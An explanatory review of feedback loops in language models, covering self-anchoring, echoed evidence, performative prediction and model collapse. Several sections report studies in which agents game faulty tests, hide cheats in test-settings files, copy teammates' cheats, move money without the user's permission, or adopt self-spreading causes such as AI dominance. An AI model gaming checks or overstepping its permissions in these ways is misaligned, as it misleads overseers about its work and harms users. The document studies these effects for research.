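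Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The first answer came from Gemma's existing knowledge, so seeing it again added no evidence about the city. Yet without advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. The causal theory predicts this error for a model that conditions on its own answer as if an informed person had given it.

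Simple copying is an unlikely cause. In a control test, researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time.

The pull also depended on who was said to have given the first answer. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, so showing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. This looks like a tendency to stay consistent with oneself, but the same result could come from inferring that the assistant's answers are likely to be right, if the assistant's lines in the training data came mostly from well-informed people.

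As with the running totals, self-delusion cannot explain why a model leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected, because nothing about the sum is hidden. Copying, a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, or an inference about what kind of author wrote it could explain the behavior. Teaching a model not to treat its own answers as evidence about hidden facts might correct its confidence about latitudes but would not necessarily stop it from continuing a wrong sum.

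## What happens when the output returns through tools, users or other models?

Even if a model learned to discount its own earlier answers, it could still be misled when those answers came back from outside. Suppose an assistant guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, and the user replies, "So it was Maxwell." The name now counts as an observation, which the model is supposed to learn from, but how much it should learn depends on why the user said it.

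### When the user repeats the answer

As before, ten people are equally likely to have written the paper, and the model picked "Maxwell" at random. If the user knows nothing about the paper and simply repeats what the assistant wrote, the user will say "Maxwell" whoever the author is:

- Maxwell is the author: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Someone else is the author: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- P(Maxwell | the user's reply) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

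The reply adds no evidence. But the model may take the user for an independent reader who names the right author 95% of the time and spreads any errors evenly over the other nine names. Such a reader would wrongly say "Maxwell" in only 0.56% of cases:

- Maxwell is the author: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Someone else is the author: 0.9 × 0.0056 = 0.005
- P(Maxwell | the user's reply) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.005) = 0.95

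If the model counts a second echo as another independent report, its confidence rises to 99.97%. Treating the original guess as an intervention does not prevent this, because it removes the factor for the model's own choice but keeps the factor for the user's reply. That second factor is correct only if it accounts for the user having read the guess.

Most users are neither pure echoes nor independent readers. Suppose that a user sometimes repeats the assistant's answer without checking, and otherwise looks it up and is right 95% of the time. The correct probability then depends heavily on how often the user checks:

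| How often the user just repeats the answer | Probability of Maxwell after the user agrees |
|---|---|
| Never | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

A correction does not lose its value in this way, so disagreement is much better evidence than agreement. If the user replies that Blake wrote the paper, the probability that Blake wrote it is 95% in every row except the last. The reply could not occur in that row, because a user who only repeats the answer would never name Blake.

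### Do models discount copies?

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the rule that a report that only relays an earlier observation should not change a probability estimate, however often it returns. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to estimate such probabilities, then tested them with prompts that stated which reports were new observations and which only relayed old ones. After eight relays that each quoted the model's previous estimate, the models' log-odds had still moved by about 1 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%.

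News reports raise the same problem, since many newspapers print the same agency story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed language models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that three of the models accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
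|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a similar note | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and made no clear use of the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but discounted the copies too much. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as one report, yet Gemini accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. It was also more likely to accept a claim when the reports were reworded than when they were identical. This matters when a model's own claims return to it, because people and other models usually rephrase what they pass on. A standard program for detecting copied text flagged none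 of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

It is hard to write a simple instruction for how much to discount reports from the same source, because the extra reports can still add information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much three agreeing reports from one source should count when each is right 65% of the time. They count as three reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol complied almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse when the errors were independent. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies.

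A model is also more likely to accept an error of its own that returns as input, because the error is the kind it tends to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with 12 models and found that the models accepted wrong answers from outside more readily when these matched their own typical mistakes. This applies when a model writes a wrong number into a file and later reads it back. In arithmetic, the models gave their own initial leanings only 20% to 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. They gave these leanings less weight when the outside answer came from a tool than when a user stated it. On a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still used it in 93% to 100% of cases.

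A model does not always express more confidence as it builds on its own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence that three commercial models stated over five turns of doing this. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, falling from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. On factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% or higher, which left little room to detect a rise.

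### Chasing a score

Feedback can contain new information and still mislead a model if it measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. Researchers usually study it in training, but in 2024 Alexander Pan and others described a version that happens in context, without further training.

"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" distinguishes two mechanisms by which feedback can lead a model to cause harm while pursuing its goal. In output refinement, the model sees how well its last output did and writes a new version. For example, an agent that writes posts for Twitter can read its earlier posts and make the next one more provocative, which raises engagement but also toxicity. In policy refinement, the model changes its course of action after a setback. For example, an agent that gets an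 "insufficient balance" error while paying an invoice might move money from another account without asking the user. Neither larger models nor more careful instructions reliably prevented such behaviour. Tests that use a single prompt and answer can miss it, because it develops over several rounds.

*LCO* (2026) repeated both kinds of test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two large open models to evaluate a remedy. The engagement scores were GPT-3.5's estimates of what people like, so the experiment is a good test of the mechanism but a poor guide to how real readers would respond.

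In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model both wrote and graded essays. The writer revised each essay in response to the grader's comments, and people graded the results by the same criteria. The model's grades drifted from the human grades. The writer received the comments as outside feedback, but they came from the same model, which could miss the same flaws in both roles.

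More recent models still have this weakness when the feedback is wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for the programs they were writing. A model with a correct program should have kept it, but even the newest models in the study often changed their code to pass the faulty tests.

### Conversations between copies

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each receives the other's words as observations, but neither has any information the other lacks. Small shared tendencies can therefore grow uncorrected.

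The best-known example appears in the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's May 2025 report on testing the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then exchanged elaborate thanks, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations the team analyzed, an average of 96 times in each. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards from many starting points.

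The starting point still mattered, however. When the model had a specific task or role in automated safety tests, it reached this state within 50 turns in only about 13% of conversations. Conversation length mattered too. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before the spiritual stage.

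Other models converge on other subjects. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35%). Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), and Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed "performativity" (46%). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than in the original system card, probably because each conversation here counts only towards its main topic.

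In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When copies of the same model debated each other, their messages began in similar places and then moved towards a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did conversations in which neither copy had to take a side. The paper's main measure of how far apart these regions are is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula always gives a score above 1, which the paper treats as a sign of separation. Two models with identical results would score about 2, and half of the models scored less than that.

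Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A model's long conversations can therefore depend on its partner as well as its own tendencies.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts down chains of 50 steps to measure how much the original text affects the final one. At each step, a fresh copy of the model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original. A slope of 1 means the chains preserved differences between the originals, and a slope of 0 means the chains erased them.

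The chains preserved less of the original texts when the instructions were looser. They preserved the most when the models rephrased the text and the least when they continued it. Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps, but how other properties changed depended on the model. For example, chains of GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while chains of GPT-4o mini made them longer. Results after the first step sometimes differed from later ones. When the models took inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

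### Ideas that agents pass on

Agents that work together exchange messages and share files, so an idea can spread from one to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that make an agent pass them on. They gave one of six programming agents instructions to promote a cause, such as whale welfare or AI dominance over people. Another language model rewrote these instructions over several rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted if its notes to its future self clearly argued for the cause.

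In one run, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 set aside some of their programming work to start a project on whale sounds, which they recorded in their notes. Harmful causes spread less well. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI dominance as a cause in some runs, but GPT-5.4 and both Claude models in the test did not. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers consider the present risk real but limited.

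The most successful instructions often used similar language about consciousness, resonance and echoes, even when the cause was unrelated. This language resembles that of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, which could mean that models associate it with ideas that spread. But in the programming tests, one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the new versions, so some of the shared language may reflect that model's habits.

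### One agent's cheat in another agent's context

An agent can also spread a behaviour by leaving its work where others will read it, even if it doesn't promote the behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that targeted particular tests, but allowed them to stop and report the problem. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

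Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference was due to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Without a planted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never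 cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating probably spreads both because an accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed and because it shows how to do it. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected or left it unlabelled. Adding a note that an audit had later overturned the acceptance reduced the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat still supplies working code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Similarly, error messages did little to stop small models from repeating a failed command in their context.

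Authorship also had some effect, but in the opposite direction from the experiments on self-correction. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A teammate's accepted cheat may give an agent better evidence of what the system permits than its own does.

The habit persisted mainly while the cheat stayed in the context. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

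Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later. If honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. On a second problem, with the code out of sight, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the loop did not sustain itself.

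Models differ a great deal in how much such output affects them, and their ranking varies between studies. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models that learned to cheat, then showed those models' programs to other models as examples. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Some trained models hid the cheat in a file that looked like ordinary test settings, and this version spread better than one that stopped the test program early.

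When the original cheater was removed and each agent learned from the one before it, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats across all the problems, so the loop was damping. On hard problems, where there were few honest solutions to copy, some chains of agents kept cheating. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common after the original cheater was removed, and the programs contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it.

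### Users and chatbots

People can also mistake a model's repetition of their views for confirmation. An agreeable chatbot may restate a user's opinion more confidently, and the user may then return with a stronger version. Some writers use "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling" to describe reported cases of people becoming dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Such cases can't show how common this is, or whether these people would have developed the beliefs without the chatbot.

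*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the loop does not require an irrational user. A simulated user who applied Bayes' rule correctly could still spiral into a false belief when the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users. The risk remained when the chatbot never stated anything false, presumably because it could still choose which true facts to mention. It also remained when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but real conversations may not meet its assumptions.

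In controlled experiments by Glickman and Sharot, which Huang and colleagues cite, people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI system became more biased in their own judgements. Those experiments mostly used short judgement tasks, which are very different from weeks of personal conversation.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop across a population of users, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people and then learn them again, until false beliefs become hard to dislodge. Besides simulations, it analyzes real conversations with GPT models and finds that the range of ideas in users' messages narrowed after the release of new versions and remained narrower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or different tasks, and either could narrow the range of topics without changing anyone's beliefs.

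## What happens when outputs become training data?

Developers regularly retrain their models on new data, and some of that data depends on what the earlier model did. A forecast can change people's behaviour, and the new data then includes the changed behaviour. A model's text can also become training data directly. The effect of either loop depends largely on how strongly the new data still reflects something other than the model.

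### A forecast that changes its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper uses the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

Their theory treats the choice of a model as an intervention. Let θ now stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, instead of for a hidden fact. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that would result from using the model with those parameters. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on that data:

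PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The symbol θ appears twice because a change to the model changes both its predictions and the data they have to match. The usual theory of training holds the data fixed.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts attendance at a yearly festival, and higher forecasts attract more visitors. If the forecast is θ thousand, attendance averages 10 + 0.5θ thousand. Without a forecast, about 10,000 people come, so the first model predicts 10. That forecast raises the average to 15, so the retrained model predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5. Later forecasts approach 20, where retraining no longer changes the forecast because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

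The final forecast is as accurate as random variation allows, but half the visitors come because of it. Comparing the forecasts with attendance would not reveal this, since the two agree.

### When does retraining settle?

The first forecast was too low by 10, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5. The gap halves each time because attendance changes by half as much as the forecast. If attendance changed by more than the forecast, the gap would grow instead. If a high forecast kept people away, so that attendance averaged 10 − 0.5θ, the forecasts would alternate between too high and too low before settling at about 6.7.

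Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if ε < γ/β. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the multiplier in the festival example is ε = 0.5.

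A model that retraining no longer changes is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data this model produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model would produce. In the festival example, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ.

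Suppose an event's probability is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast, which matches the probability it produces, is 75%, because 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. Its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, although the event then happens only about 77% of the time. Its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the event's probability further from 50% and makes the event easier to predict. Minimizing the error can therefore favor a forecast that misstates the event's probability over a stable one that matches it.

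### Settling on the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Its example is a formula that can be read as a bus company's accounts. The company runs θ buses, up to 10. Each bus earns z, and running all of them costs θ²/2, so the profit is θz − θ²/2. People rely on buses more when there are more of them, so z = 0.75θ.

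Every year, the company takes last year's earnings per bus as given and chooses the most profitable number of buses, which is θ = z. If it starts with 8 buses, this happens:

| Year | Buses | Earnings per bus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Each decision is the best one for the latest data, yet profit falls every year, and the company ends up with no buses and no passengers. That is the only stable point and the least profitable one. Running all 10 buses would bring in 25, but the company never finds this out because its calculation leaves out the passengers' response.

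In this example, β and γ are both 1. Retraining converges when ε is below γ/β = 1, but it converges to the worst model when ε is also above γ/(2β) = 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. Here, however, their result only guarantees that the two are at most 15 buses apart, which is uninformative because the company's maximum is 10. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model, then using that estimate to choose the model.

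Accuracy is not a sufficient test either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning that events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, even if people respond to the predictions abruptly. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 50% and 100% would both be perfectly calibrated, but the first would be uninformative, while the second would leave no uncertainty. Perdomo also proves that calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

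### How well does the theory fit a language model?

The convergence proof assumes a loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, so retraining may end in different places depending on where it starts. The proof also assumes that small changes in the model have small effects on the data. But a slight change in a language model's probabilities can change which token it picks, and the public may adopt a new version suddenly. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is false.

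Their theory also assumes a world without memory, in which the same model always produces the same data. But the web still contains text from earlier models, and people remember what they have read. Memory can turn a damping loop into an amplifying one. Suppose 60% of last year's festival visitors come back, in addition to the 10 + 0.5θ who would come anyway, where θ is the forecast. Attendance would settle if only the forecast or only the returning visitors affected it. But if the forecast equals last year's attendance, the two effects together make each year's attendance 1.1 times the previous year's, plus 10, so it grows without limit.

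*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes extensions in which the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model. It also explains that developers usually look for stable models instead of optimal ones because they can check stability using only the data the model produces, whereas to check optimality they would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

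Small trials can mislead developers too. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a navigation app tested in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the trial group behaves as predicted but the wider population does not. For instance, a recommended road may stay fast while only the testers take it, then fill up once everyone has the app. The researchers prove limits on the resulting error and find that the more a model changes people's behaviour, the less reliably its developers can learn about the population from the data. They illustrate this with German unemployment records, where a prediction of long-term unemployment can lead a job centre to offer training that makes the prediction false.

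Gao and colleagues extend the theory to systems in which a language model helps produce its own training data. They study a router, a program that decides which responses a system samples and then learns from those responses. A sampling error in one round affects the data in the next, so a margin of error calculated from the latest round alone is too narrow. For example, if each round passes on 90% of the previous error, the total variance ends up 1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 times that of a single round, and a 95% interval based on that round alone would contain the right value only about 61% of the time. Their method corrects for this but assumes the same well-behaved loss as the original theory.

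### Why copies of copies lose variety

At the festival, 10,000 people came whatever the newspaper wrote, and this outside influence pulled every forecast towards the same value. If attendance instead averaged exactly the forecast θ, every forecast would be stable and nothing would correct a random error. The same is true when a model learns only from the previous model's output.

Suppose we draw n numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so each generation's variance is on average 1 − 1/n times the previous one's. With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 0.37 after 100 generations and to 0.007 after 500.

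Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that the same factor applies to words. They measure diversity by the chance that two words drawn from the model in the same context differ. The next model's probabilities are the word frequencies in a sample of n words from the previous model. If we draw twice from those frequencies, we pick the same item of the sample with probability 1/n, and the words match. Otherwise, we have two independent words from the previous model. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n. Eventually only one word is left, and the chance that it is a given word equals that word's original probability.

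Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when fitting the variance keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average stays the same, but one increase and one decrease leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up while the variance shrinks in almost all the others.

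This takes roughly n generations, which is very slow for a large data set. Rare words disappear much sooner. For words that make up a tiny share of a large text, a formula by Suresh and colleagues gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 10 generations | Still present after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

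These calculations concern ideal models whose only errors come from limited samples. Real networks also make other errors, which can speed up the loss or introduce new mistakes.

### The 2024 experiment and the reply

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They define model collapse as a process in which generated data degrade each new generation of models. The models first lose information about rare cases, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

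Shumailov et al. (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue every passage in the training set, then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations. Over several generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Performance on real articles got worse, but only slightly if they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

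The models generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the first effect. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation and, as Arora and colleagues found, produces very repetitive text. Some narrowing would therefore have occurred even with unlimited samples.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new data on the web accumulates alongside older data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones in the training data, the error on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the old, the error stayed the same or fell.

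Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model explains the difference. If every generation replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the total and adds squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many follow.

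Models can still lose detail when the error is limited. In a test with images of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language test started from stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so it doesn't show how well accumulation preserves the much greater variety of human writing.

Part of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase in error and the disappearance of rare cases. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude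 that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, a scenario they consider unrealistic, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

### How much real data is enough?

Accumulating data limits the error, but eliminating the error requires new information from outside the loop. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyze a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of real and generated data, without labels to tell them apart. They prove that the fit approaches the true distribution if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small that share is. The share can also shrink over time if it does so slowly enough. When all batches are the same size, a share of 1/ln(t) in round t is enough, but 1/√t is not.

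However, the fit may improve very slowly. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above one half, it improves more slowly. This set-up implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, compared with twice as much if all of it is real. Detecting and removing generated data could therefore greatly reduce the training needed.

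*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a much more pessimistic result, called strong model collapse, in which generated data making up as little as 0.1% of the training set can stop a model from improving as that set grows. Both results can hold if the generated data come from different sources. In the process that Turgeman and Tirer study, each new model generates the next batch, so the generated data get better as the model does. If the generated data always come from the same flawed model, a larger training set contains the same flaw in the same proportion.

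The largest experiment suggests that the kind of generated text matters at least as much as the amount. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some training sets contained web pages that a language model had rephrased, and others contained textbooks that it had written from keywords or outlines:

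- With one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web pages, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web pages alone, if the training set was large.
- With rephrased pages alone, training was no faster than with ordinary pages.
- With one third textbooks, models eventually did better than with web pages alone, but with two thirds they did worse.
- With textbooks alone, they did much worse.

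A rephrased page still contains information from its human author, while a generated textbook depends mostly on what the model had already learned. This fits the results of the telephone game, in which rephrasing preserved more of the original text than free continuation did. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results don't show what would happen if the next model rephrased already rephrased text.

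### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in a deployed product. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures as metaphors. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the other responses.

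OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with reinforcement learning, using a reward for playful language. Its researchers compared answers to the same tasks and found that this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets they examined. During training, the words also became more common in answers generated without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers as examples for fine-tuning, which made later models even more likely to use the words.

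Random copying alone would not produce such a steady rise. When a model learns from an unselected sample of its own text, each word's expected frequency stays the same, but most rare words eventually disappear. A rare word spreads if something favours it in every round, as the reward did in this case. For example, if answers that mentioned goblins were 20% more likely to enter each new training set, mentions of goblins would become about six times as common after ten rounds.

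The evidence for the reward's role is stronger than the evidence for the fine-tuning loop. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without those examples. GPT-5.5 had also started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes the case as a feedback loop, but it relies on OpenAI's account and adds no independent evidence.

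OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The search had also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of its programming agent, Codex.

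## Can training remove the loop?

Training can teach a model not to treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. To learn this, the model has to act during training, and something outside it has to supply either the right action or the real result. Recordings of experts are not enough without further assumptions.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues describe a method for cases in which an expert who knows the hidden variable can help with the training. Take the five-armed slot machine. Before each game, a program picks the best arm at random and tells the expert but not the model. Every turn then has four steps:

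1. The model predicts which arm the expert would pull next, giving each arm a probability.
2. The model samples an arm from these probabilities and pulls it. This pull goes into the model's memory.
3. The expert names the arm it would have pulled. The more probability the model gave that arm, the lower its loss. The program then discards the expert's answer, so the game continues from the model's own pull.
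4. The model predicts whether its pull will pay out, and a second loss compares this prediction with the real result.

They call step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the loss depends on a pull that never happened.

Training adjusts each weight according to how it contributed to the loss. When calculating that contribution, the program has to treat the sampled pull as a fixed input that no weight influenced. Otherwise, the model could lower its later losses by choosing pulls that make the expert easier to predict.

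The training games in which the model first pulled arm 1 and won nothing show why the method works. The model had no information about which arm was best, so it was as likely to pull arm 1 when that arm was bad as when it was best. Arm 1 is therefore the best arm in only 8% of these games, the same figure as for an intervention. The expert would pull arm 1 next in 60% of the games where it is best and 10% of the others, or about 14% overall. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the expert names each arm, so the model learns to pull arm 1 again 14% of the time.

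A model trained on recordings of the expert learns a different probability, because the expert pulls arm 1 again 27% of the time after pulling it and losing. Arm 1 is still the best arm in a third of those games.

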